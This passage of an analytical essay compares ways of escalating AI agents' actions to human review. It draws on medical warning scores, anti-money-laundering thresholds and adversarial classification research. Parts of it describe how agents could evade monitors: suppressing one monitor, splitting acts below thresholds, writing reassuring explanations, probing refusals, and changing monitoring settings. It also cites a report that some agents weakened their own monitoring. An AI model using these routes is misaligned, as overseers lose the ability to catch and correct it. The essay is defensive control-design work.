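The person recording the measurements can have a reason to avoid an escalation, as can the person being monitored. A nurse who records 21 breaths a minute instead of 20 adds 2 points to a patient's National Early Warning Score, and may then have to call a doctor. *Is everyone really breathing 20 times a minute?* (Badawy et al., 2017) examined 36,966 hospital stays and found that recorded breathing rates clustered at 18 and 20. Heart rates, which machines usually measure, had a much more natural spread.

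Habit explains this pattern at least as well as avoidance does, even though 20 is the highest breathing rate that scores no points. Staff who count breaths for 30 seconds and double the result can only record even numbers, and some probably write down a normal-looking figure without counting. The cluster at 18 is also too far from the boundary for avoidance to explain it easily. A better test would be to change the boundary and see whether the cluster moves. Whatever the cause, a score can't reflect a rise in breathing rate that nobody recorded, and automatic measurement would help.

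Nershi expected exchanges to check identities at a fixed threshold, because a regulator can easily verify that they do. He expected them to neglect looking for suspicious behaviour below the threshold, a vague and costly task that brings them no direct benefit. Users of coding agents have a similar incentive to reduce their workload when they write broad exemptions to stop approval requests.

People can also escalate too much. The House committee's leaders complain that penalties for missed reports lead banks to file defensively, which protects the bank but leaves others to sort through the reports. A company that blames its reviewers for every miss but never for a needless escalation should expect them to escalate defensively too.

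A learned aggregator is more exposed than a written rule to pressure on reviewers, because their decisions become its training labels. If a tired reviewer marks doubtful cases as harmless to clear the queue, a written rule will still escalate the next such case, but a model retrained on those labels will give it a lower score. Having a second person relabel a small random sample would reveal the problem.

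### What happens when people respond to a score

In the main mathematical models of gaming, people compare what they would gain from a different decision with the effort or expense of changing the features that determine it. The Justice Department (2018) took a similar view of crime, telling Congress that it "is a business."

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models a contest between a classifier and an adversary who knows how it works. The adversary finds the change that would make a harmful case pass as harmless with the least effort, and makes it if the gain outweighs the effort. The classifier's designer anticipates this by working out, for each case that looks harmless, which harmful cases an adversary would have disguised to look like it, and adding their probabilities to the estimate of harm. In tests on spam, a filter designed this way did much better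 than an ordinary one against senders who adapted.

To apply the adjustment to the three-monitor example, suppose whoever is behind the harmful actions can keep monitor B from firing on them with almost no effort but can't affect A or C. The rule "escalate if B or C fires" then catches 3.0 of the day's 10 harmful actions instead of 7.2. A team that reviews 300 cases in the old order of likelihood ratios catches 3.5 instead of 7.4, because it spends about 200 reviews on B's alarms, all of which are now false.

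A designer who expected this would ignore B. Harmful actions that used to set off both A and B would now set off only A, so an alarm from A alone would raise the odds of harm by a factor of 56 instead of 22. Reviewing C's alarms first and then A's would catch 4.6 failures. Retraining would eventually produce the same order, but so would an engineer who noticed that B, which normally fires on six harmful actions a day, no longer fired on any confirmed failure. Neither retraining nor the engineer could recover all the lost catches, because one of the three monitors no longer provides useful information.

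### How far the threshold has to move

*Strategic Classification* (2016), by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, studies a slightly different situation, in which the decision-maker publishes a classifier first and everyone it judges, honest or not, may then spend money or effort to change their features. Its example is a school that predicts success from the number of books in a child's home. The prediction may work well until the school announces its method and parents start buying books.

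Suppose a bank scores customers on a single feature from 0 to 100, where higher is more suspicious, and wants to review everyone whose true score is 60 or more. Avoiding a review is worth €200 to each customer, and lowering the score by one point costs €20, so a customer will pay for a reduction of up to 10 points. If the bank publishes a threshold of 60, everyone with a true score between 60 and 70 can profitably get below it, and the bank has to lower the threshold to 50 to catch them.

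| True score | What happens with a threshold of 60 | What happens with a threshold of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Passes | Passes |
| 55 | Passes | Pays about €100 to pass |
| 65 | Pays about €100 to pass | The bank reviews the case |
| 75 | The bank reviews the case | The bank reviews the case |

In general, the threshold has to move by the agent's gain from avoiding review divided by its loss from changing the score by one point. Hardt and colleagues prove that a near-optimal classifier can be learned efficiently when the agent's loss from a change has a simple form like this one. When that loss can take any form, even a good approximation is computationally hard to find.

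The lower threshold also affects honest customers. Suppose that each day 300 of them have a true score of 60 or more, and another 900 have one between 50 and 60. If the 900 all adapt, the bank has no more false alarms than it wanted, but those customers spend about €90,000 a day proving something that was already true. If they don't adapt, perhaps because they never read the policy, the bank has 1,200 false alarms instead of 300.

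Choosing inputs that are expensive to fake is therefore better than moving the threshold. If a one-point reduction cost €100, the threshold would only have to move by two points. But an agent can write a reassuring explanation of its action at almost no cost, so no threshold would be low enough for a score that depends on that explanation. Anthropic avoids this problem by hiding the agent's own messages from its automatic check.

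Written rules have an advantage against gaming when they refer to an action's effect. An agent trying to delete a live database can describe the deletion in many ways, but if a rule requires approval for the deletion itself, the agent can avoid the rule only by not deleting the database. The control has to be on the database so that it covers every way of deleting the data, not just one form of command.

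Exemptions can be gamed because nobody checks the actions they cover. In the earlier example, exempting one tool was worthwhile only if that tool accounted for less than about 3% of failures. The tool's share of failures is measured from past cases, and it would rise if agents moved harmful actions to the exempt tool. A layered design with many exemptions could therefore be easier to game than the learned score inside it.

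### Whether secrecy protects a trained score better

An organisation can keep a written rule secret, so the argument supporters sometimes make for trained scores, that nobody can game a model they can't read, also applies to secret rules. Danish banks set their own confidential thresholds for raising alerts. In *Searching for Smurfs*, Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023) looked for bunching below two of these thresholds at Spar Nord, a bank with about 440,000 clients.

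The study found no sign that criminals were splitting payments to stay below the bank's thresholds, but its method could miss small amounts of splitting. In simulations with 250,000 payments, it usually detected splitting when criminals had split one payment in 1,000. With 50,000 payments, it failed at that level but succeeded at one in 200. The method also assumes that criminals stay close to the threshold, so it would miss those who keep well below it. Jensen worked for the bank, which had an interest in finding out whether its thresholds had leaked, but also in being able to say that they hadn't.

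Together with the bunching on cryptocurrency exchanges, this suggests that keeping the threshold secret matters more than whether people chose it or it was learned in training. The comparison is loose because the two studies cover different customers and kinds of payment, and neither tested a trained score.

Secrecy can fail if an insider talks. Jensen and colleagues cite several cases of bank employees who helped criminals launder money, and warn that confidential thresholds can give a false sense of security. A trained model is somewhat harder to leak, since an employee can reveal a threshold in one sentence but would find it harder to pass on 2,000 trees. But a criminal needs only one reliable way to lower the score. A bank can replace a leaked threshold the same day, while replacing a model's inputs may take months.

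The system's decisions also give away information. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, proved that someone who can submit test cases to certain simple classifiers and see the decisions can find a near-optimal way past them in a practical number of attempts. More complicated models may take more attempts, but whatever the design, the organisation should reveal as little as it can about each decision and limit how often anyone can try again.

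The reasons Claude Code gives for its refusals help a well-meaning agent but also show where the limit is. A person takes over after repeated refusals, which limits how much an agent can learn by trying.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that hiding a classifier can increase its errors when people have to guess how it works. In the bank example, a threshold of 50 gives the intended result only if honest customers with scores between 50 and 60 know they need to adapt. This is less of a concern where honest users have no reason to change their behaviour. A company can reasonably keep its thresholds confidential, but it should test how many failures it would catch if the thresholds leaked.

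### Random review

One defence works equally well whether or not anyone knows the score. The company picks some of the actions that it didn't escalate, entirely at random, and has people review them. If it reviews a share *r* of these actions and somebody repeats a harmful act *n* times, the chance that reviewers see it at least once is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

With *r* at 0.1%, an act repeated 1,000 times has a 63% chance of being picked for review at least once, and one repeated 3,000 times has a 95% chance. Random review almost always misses a single act. It therefore complements a threshold, because an agent that splits one large act into many small ones lowers the score of each but gives reviewers more chances to find one.

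The formula assumes that the company draws each action separately. If reviewers instead pick 0.1% of sessions and read each one in full, an act repeated 1,000 times within one session has only a 0.1% chance of being seen. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise the act. If they noticed only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the 63% chance of detection would fall to 13%.

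On the day of 100,000 actions, a 0.1% sample would take about 100 of the 300 reviews. A version with fewer random reviews would escalate whenever B or C fires and use the remaining 83 reviews for a random sample of everything else. With independent monitors and no gaming, that sample would find a failure about once every 14 months, whereas using the same reviews on actions that set off only A would find one about every five days. Random review is a poor way to catch ordinary failures, but it gives the company a 56% chance of noticing something that has happened 1,000 times without setting off B or C, and an estimate of how often its rules miss failures.

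The company can get more from the sample by checking dangerous kinds of action more often. If agents make 500 unflagged changes to live data a day, reviewing a tenth of them takes 50 reviews, and a single harmful change has a 10% chance of being seen. That chance is far too low for an action that would be disastrous the first time, so the company needs a rule that requires approval for such actions every time.

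Random review deters people only if the penalty is large enough. If 0.1% of acts are reviewed, someone who gains €200 from each act would have to expect to lose more than €200,000 when caught, which is one reason tax and banking laws rely on heavy penalties. A company can't count on an agent to respond to the threat of punishment. For agents, the main benefit of random review is that people find out about misconduct and can fix the system.

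### Keeping the controls away from the agent

An agent with access to a company's computers might be able to change the monitoring settings, whereas a bank customer can change a deposit but not the $10,000 threshold. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them. If an agent can do this, the choice between a written rule and a trained score hardly matters, because the agent can avoid both by changing a setting.

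The escalation logic therefore belongs on a system that the agent can never change and can read only where necessary. So do the thresholds, the list of exemptions, the logs, the retraining labels and the program that draws the random sample. If agents may edit any file in a project folder without review, the escalation rules can't be kept in that folder. An agent also shouldn't be able to approve a change to the rules on a user's behalf, even if the user has asked it to tidy up the configuration.

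The separate system also has to detect when a monitor stops sending results. Otherwise, a rule that acts only on alarms will let every action through, and a learned aggregator may treat the missing result as a sign that the action is harmless. It is safer to block risky actions, as Claude Code does when its check returns no verdict, and to alert a person who can find out why the monitor stopped without relying on the agent.

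## How each design copes with failures it has not seen

A monitor that stops sending results is fairly easy to notice. For the equivalent problem in hospitals, the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (March 2020) said that somebody should respond immediately if staff have working equipment but can't get a reading from a patient. Within weeks, wards faced a harder problem, as some patients got much worse while their NEWS2 scores barely moved, even though staff had every reading.

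### Oxygen and NEWS2 in spring 2020

NEWS2 gives 2 points to any patient who needs extra oxygen, regardless of the amount. This mattered a great deal for patients with COVID-19. *Trajectories of vital signs in patients with COVID-19* found that they deteriorated faster than patients with other viral pneumonias and needed more and more oxygen, while most of their other vital signs were only slightly abnormal.

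In the blog post *'Stably unstable'*, Claire, a nurse who visits deteriorating patients across a hospital, gives the example of two patients who each take 21 breaths a minute and have an oxygen saturation of 96%, with everything else normal. One is on 2 litres of oxygen and the other on 15, the most that ward staff can give. Both score 4, one point short of the threshold for calling Claire's team. The team found patients by looking for high scores on an electronic system, so the patient on 15 litres would not have stood out.

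The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), which investigated safety risks in the NHS, received a referral about such cases. HSIB's *Early warning scores to detect deterioration in COVID-19 inpatients* (2020) describes general wards with few respiratory specialists, where reassigned staff had sometimes learned to use the score but not to look for other signs. One patient's oxygen saturation fell sharply within half an hour without changing the score, and help came late. Other patients had reached 5 points before they needed more oxygen. Under the College's March guidance, staff were to respond when a score of 5 or more was new for the patient, so a patient who stayed at 7 might not prompt another call.

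The UK's first known COVID-19 case was on 29 January 2020. On 14 April, 11 weeks later, the Royal College of Physicians told staff to call a competent decision-maker about any increase in a COVID-19 patient's oxygen needs, and to check the patient at least hourly until the decision-maker's review. The current version of the statement, *NEWS2 and deterioration in COVID-19* (2020), is dated 1 July. HSIB published its report on 30 July.

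HSIB presents the statement as a response to its concerns, but the College had probably heard about the problem from doctors too. HSIB says that the College based the statement on the experience of its clinical advisers and their contacts, and that it thanked HSIB for "also" raising the issue.

The new instruction was an override rule, and it shows how quickly people can write one. The College didn't need labelled failures, and hospitals didn't have to change their charts or software. But the instruction didn't change the score on the screen either, so it worked only if staff remembered it. In December, the Royal College of Emergency Medicine was still reminding doctors, in its safety brief *NEWS2 and oxygen requirement* (2020), that the score might not rise.

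### Whether the score itself needed changing

Some doctors wanted to change the score instead of adding an instruction. Lim, Pan and Barker (2020) titled their letter *NEWS2 system requires modification to identify deteriorating patients with COVID-19*.

In *The performance of the National Early Warning Score* (2021), Kostakis, Smith and colleagues tested how well the score predicted death or a move to intensive care within 24 hours at a hospital in Portsmouth. The AUROC was 0.882 for 405 admissions with confirmed COVID-19, and ranged from 0.842 to 0.894 in four comparison groups, including patients from the same weeks of 2018 and 2019. Kostakis and colleagues concluded that the score did not need to change. Researchers had developed the score's predecessor at the same hospital, which may have helped the score perform well there. But a review of several studies, *The Prognostic Accuracy of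 National Early Warning Score 2*, also found that the score performed well in COVID-19, while advising clinicians to watch for any increase in oxygen.

In their journal letter *The performance of the National Early Warning Score in hospitalised patients*, Villar, Machiwenyika and colleagues (2021) objected that AUROC hides the problem. In their example, a patient who scores 5 on room air (21% oxygen) scores 7 on 30% oxygen and still scores 7 on 40% or 50%. With a statistical score fitted to past patients, the estimated risk is 1% on room air and 3%, 7% and 28% at the three higher oxygen levels.

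Both sides could be right. Most pairs of readings that AUROC compares differ in breathing rate, saturation or whether the patient needs oxygen, so the score can usually rank them correctly. Ties between patients on 2 litres and 15 litres of oxygen have little effect on AUROC, but they matter much more to a nurse deciding whether one patient has become worse since noon.

In *Reply to: Performance of the National Early Warning Score*, Kostakis and colleagues answered that they knew of no published research on how often the yes-or-no oxygen item had delayed help for COVID-19 patients. They also noted that the statistical score came from data on patients recovering from heart surgery. Villar had helped develop that score, so both sides had some stake in the dispute.

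The statistical score does better in this example partly because it uses the oxygen concentration, which NEWS2 doesn't. A model trained only on the NEWS2 inputs would also give the patient the same risk at 30% and 50% oxygen. People can add the concentration to a points score too, which raised the AUROC for ward patients on oxygen from 0.811 to 0.823 in *The effect of fractional inspired oxygen concentration on early warning score performance*. The average gain is small, but it could be large for the few patients whose oxygen needs rise quickly.

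### Sepsis alerts at 24 US hospitals

A trained model had a different problem that spring. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which did poorly in later tests. The researchers used the same alert threshold throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Because the pandemic reached the hospitals at different times, they aligned each hospital's figures to the week of its first COVID-19 case.

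| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Daily alerts rose by 43% between three weeks before and three weeks after the first case, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan's pause came three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

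The study didn't measure whether the alerts were correct, so it can't show that the model became less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share of patients with an alert from 9% to 14%, but the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than those they replaced, or whom the model scored differently for some other reason.

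Many of these alerts may have been about people in real danger. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. In Portsmouth, 3.3% of readings from COVID-19 patients were followed within a day by death or a move to intensive care, compared with 0.7% to 0.8% of readings in the same weeks of the previous two years. Even a correct alert might not have helped much, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections.

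NEWS2 scores rose, as the sepsis model's alerts did. The median score was 2 for readings from COVID-19 patients and 1 in earlier years, so the written score must also have sent more work to doctors. The sepsis model produced more alerts because its threshold was fixed, and a fixed threshold on a points score can have the same effect. These cases therefore don't support the conclusion that rules fail silently and models fail noisily. The remedies did differ, since the College fixed one known gap with a sentence, while Michigan stopped every alert, including any that were useful.

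### Three ways a failure can be unfamiliar

Written rules can work on failures their authors did not foresee. The College published NEWS2 before COVID-19 existed, and it ranked COVID-19 patients about as well as any others. This is a counterexample to half of what supporters of trained models often claim, which is that written rules catch only the failures their authors thought of, while models generalise to new ones. Whether a design copes with an unfamiliar failure depends mostly on what is new about the failure.

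A failure may produce a new mix of familiar signals. Suppose three monitors each give a score from 0 to 100 and raise an alarm at 80, and a new kind of failure scores 70 on all of them. A rule that acts only on alarms misses it, but a design that adds the scores and escalates at 200 catches it, whether the sum was chosen by people or learned in training. Simple sums handle many new mixes well because more warning signs always mean a higher total. A large set of decision trees is less predictable because it scores an unseen combination the same as the past cases that fall into the same groups, much as the decision tree in the NEWS study gave severe hypothermia 0 points. A sum can also fail if a warning sign reverses, so that a high score indicates harmless actions.

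Suppose a new kind of failure sets off only A, one of the three yes-or-no monitors from earlier sections. The rule "escalate if B or C fires" never catches it. A learned ranking with 300 reviews a day has 83 left for the roughly 1,000 actions that set off only A, so it catches about 8% of the new failures.

Other failures produce the same pattern of monitor outputs as harmless actions, so their likelihood ratio is always 1 and no way of combining the outputs can pick them out. A design that escalates 0.3% of harmless actions will escalate 0.3% of these failures, by chance. An override rule helps only if it uses information that the monitors don't. The College's oxygen rule did this, since staff could see how much oxygen a patient was getting even though the score didn't include it. For agents, a rule that requires approval for deleting a live database applies even if no monitor flags the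 deletion. Without such a rule, the company needs a new monitor or has to rely on random review.

Finally, the failures may stay the same while ordinary behaviour changes. Suppose agents start using a new tool that makes monitor B flag 1% of harmless actions instead of 0.2%. The rule "escalate if B or C fires" now sends reviewers about 1,017 cases a day instead of 217. If they pick 300 at random, they catch 2.1 of the day's 10 failures instead of 7.2. With a learned ranking that has not been retrained, they catch 6.6 instead of 7.4, because the cases where several monitors agree remain at the top. Retraining would raise the figure to 7.0 by putting actions that set off only A ahead of those that set off only B.

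Ranking accounts for most of this difference. A written rule that sends reviewers the actions with the most alarms first, and breaks ties at random, also catches 6.6. A learned score with a fixed threshold could flood reviewers as the unranked written rule does.

| What changes | "Escalate if B or C fires" | Learned ranking, top 300 | Learned ranking with override rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new failure sets off only A | Escalates none | Escalates 8% | 8%, or all if a rule covers the action |
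| No monitor reacts to a new failure | Escalates 0.2% | Escalates 0.3% | 0.3%, or all if a rule covers the action |
| B's false alarms rise fivefold | Catches fall from 7.2 to 2.1 a day | Catches fall from 7.4 to 6.6 a day | Slightly fewer than 6.6 if the rules use many reviews |

### Why retraining can repeat old blind spots

Retraining helps with an unfamiliar failure only if examples of it reach the training data. Hospitals learn which patients died regardless of their risk scores, but a company usually learns that an agent's action was harmful because somebody reviewed it. The new model's labels therefore depend on which actions the old escalation policy sent for review.

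Suppose the company reviews 300 actions a day in the order given by its learned ranking. It reviews everything that sets off B or C, plus 83 random actions from those that set off only A. A new kind of failure appears five times a day and sets off only A. That group already had 2.24 failures a day, so it now has about 7.2 among 1,005 actions, or 0.72%. The share is 0.42% among actions that set off only B, so the company should now review the A group before the B group.

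After 100 days, reviewers have found about 60 failures in the A group. What the model learns from them depends on how engineers treat the unreviewed actions.

| Treatment of unreviewed actions | Actions in training that set off only A | Known failures among them | Share the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as harmless | 100,500 | 60 | 0.06% |
| Leave them out | 8,300 | 60 | 0.72% |

Counting unreviewed actions as harmless makes the A group look 12 times safer than it is. The retrained model then still ranks the B group above the A group, and the company catches 7.8 of the day's 15 failures instead of the 8.4 it would catch with the right order. Each round of retraining repeats the mistake, because the A group's low ranking limits how many of its failures reviewers can find.

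Leaving out the unreviewed actions gives the right answer here only because the company chose the 83 actions at random. If reviewers had picked the ones that looked odd, the share would probably be too high. If the company had reviewed only actions that set off B or C, it would have no labels for the A group. The old policy would then have escalated every failure in the company's records, so a test on those records would give that policy a sensitivity of 100%.

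The remedy is to give every group some chance of review and to weight the results. If reviewers see one in 12 actions from a group, each labelled action should count as 12 in training. Rarely reviewed groups then have large weights and uncertain estimates, but the errors are not consistently in one direction.

Written rules have the same problem, because an engineer who adjusts a rule after reading confirmed failures sees only what the old rule escalated. But an engineer can add a rule after one incident report or a warning from another company, whereas one more example would barely change most trained models. The College, for example, added a rule based on its advisers' experience.

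### Three methods that picked different alerts

Security teams face the same labelling problem. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, note that an alert gets a label only after an analyst has reviewed it. They used data from a large Indonesian telecommunications company to compare three methods for choosing alerts, each less dependent on these labels than ordinary training is. They trained two of the methods on alerts from a 270-day period. The test used 74,909 alerts from the following 90 days, all with analysts' verdicts.

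An isolation forest looks for alerts that are easy to separate from the rest. An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct alerts that analysts have confirmed as harmless, then flags new ones that it reconstructs badly. The third method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good decisions. The first two methods could not distinguish many of the alerts, so the researchers grouped them into 503 patterns and compared the 32 that each method ranked highest.

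Harmless alerts were rare on all three lists, at zero for reinforcement learning, 0.7% for the autoencoder and 4.1% for the isolation forest. The lists also had little in common. Their overlap, measured as the number of patterns on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.007 between reinforcement learning and the isolation forest, 0.089 between reinforcement learning and the autoencoder, and zero between the isolation forest and the autoencoder. Two random lists of 32 patterns would share about two. The reinforcement learning and autoencoder lists shared about five, which is more than chance would predict but still few.

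Ghifiardi and Rachman call this "coverage insurance", because one method might catch a threat that another misses. The data supports this only weakly. Half of the alerts in the test were real threats, so three methods could easily pick different threats without any method finding something the others would miss. When the lists grew to 300 patterns, the overlaps rose to between 0.30 and 0.48. Perhaps one agent action in 10,000 is harmful, so three lists with nothing in common would probably be mostly false alarms.

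The study also has two results that are hard to reconcile. It reports that every alert chosen by both the isolation forest and reinforcement learning was a threat. But one analyst later reviewed the 149 alerts from the patterns that both methods had picked, and only 39.6% of them had a threat label.

All three methods learn from data, so the study doesn't compare rules with models, but it does report how well one fixed rule performed. The security software had already put each alert into a category, and the rule converted that category into one of nine values. That value alone had an AUROC of 0.995 against the analysts' verdicts. The isolation forest and autoencoder both reached about 0.71 with the value as an input, and both did worse than guessing without it.

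The figure of 0.995 for the category alone may be partly circular. Ghifiardi and Rachman warn that staff may have revised the software's categories using earlier verdicts, and analysts may also have relied on the category when they judged an alert. Logistic regression trained on the verdicts, with the category among its inputs, reached only 0.798, which is hard to reconcile with the higher figure.

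The verdicts may not be very reliable either. Three analysts independently reviewed the same 2,000 alerts, which came from patterns that neither the isolation forest nor reinforcement learning had ranked highly. The analysts escalated 62%, 17% and 24% of the alerts, and agreed no more often than chance would predict. A model trained on such labels would partly learn differences between the analysts who assigned them.

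The researchers then applied the isolation forest and autoencoder, unchanged, to 237,783 alerts from a government health agency. Both had an AUROC of about 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. About 61% to 63% of the alerts they ranked highest were threats, compared with 66% of all the agency's alerts. The agency's security software recorded different information, so the researchers had to use rough substitutes for some inputs. A written rule using the same substitutes could have failed too, but the engineer writing it would have had to state what each substitute meant and might have noticed that some made no sense.

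### Detecting a shift without labels

A company can check whether its cases have changed before it has labels for the new ones. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues tested this in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), using data from 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Without needing to know which patients had died, they used a statistical test to check whether the model's predictions for recent and earlier patients could plausibly come from the same distribution.

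The method detected differences between academic and community hospitals, and between patients from nursing homes and other patients. At one hospital, it also detected a change in how often doctors ordered two blood tests. Although no new disease was involved, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. When two other hospitals replaced a heart test with a more sensitive version, the method found no shift.

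The test found no significant shift over the COVID-19 pandemic data as a whole, but a 14-day moving window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A company that compares this quarter's data with last quarter's could likewise miss a shift that lasts two weeks.

Subasri and colleagues also tried retraining the model whenever the test detected a shift, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. Retraining on all recent patients worked better than retraining only on those the model had predicted correctly, or only on those it had predicted would die. Retraining only on predicted deaths resembles retraining an agent monitor only on the cases it escalated. The researchers report an AUROC gain of 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic. This looks too large, though a smaller gain is easier to believe. The unchanged model would have needed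 an AUROC of 0.56 or less, but they give figures of 0.75 to 0.87 for patients with different kinds of illness.

The same kind of check works for any escalation design, because it needs only the monitors' outputs. In the example where a new tool makes B flag more harmless actions, B's daily alarms rise from about 206 to more than 1,000, which an engineer could see within hours. Five new failures a day that set off only A are much harder to detect, because about 1,000 actions a day normally set off only A, and that number varies by about 30 from day to day by chance. Even after 100 days, the 500 extra alarms would be difficult to distinguish from chance. A failure that no monitor reacts to would not change the outputs.

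The company also has to decide what to do once it detects a shift. If it responded to B's extra alarms by switching B off, as Michigan did with its sepsis alerts, it would catch 4.6 failures a day with its 300 reviews, compared with 6.6 if it left B in the old ranking. An engineer who traced the extra alarms to the new tool could do better still by giving less weight to B's alarms about that tool, without waiting for new labelled failures.
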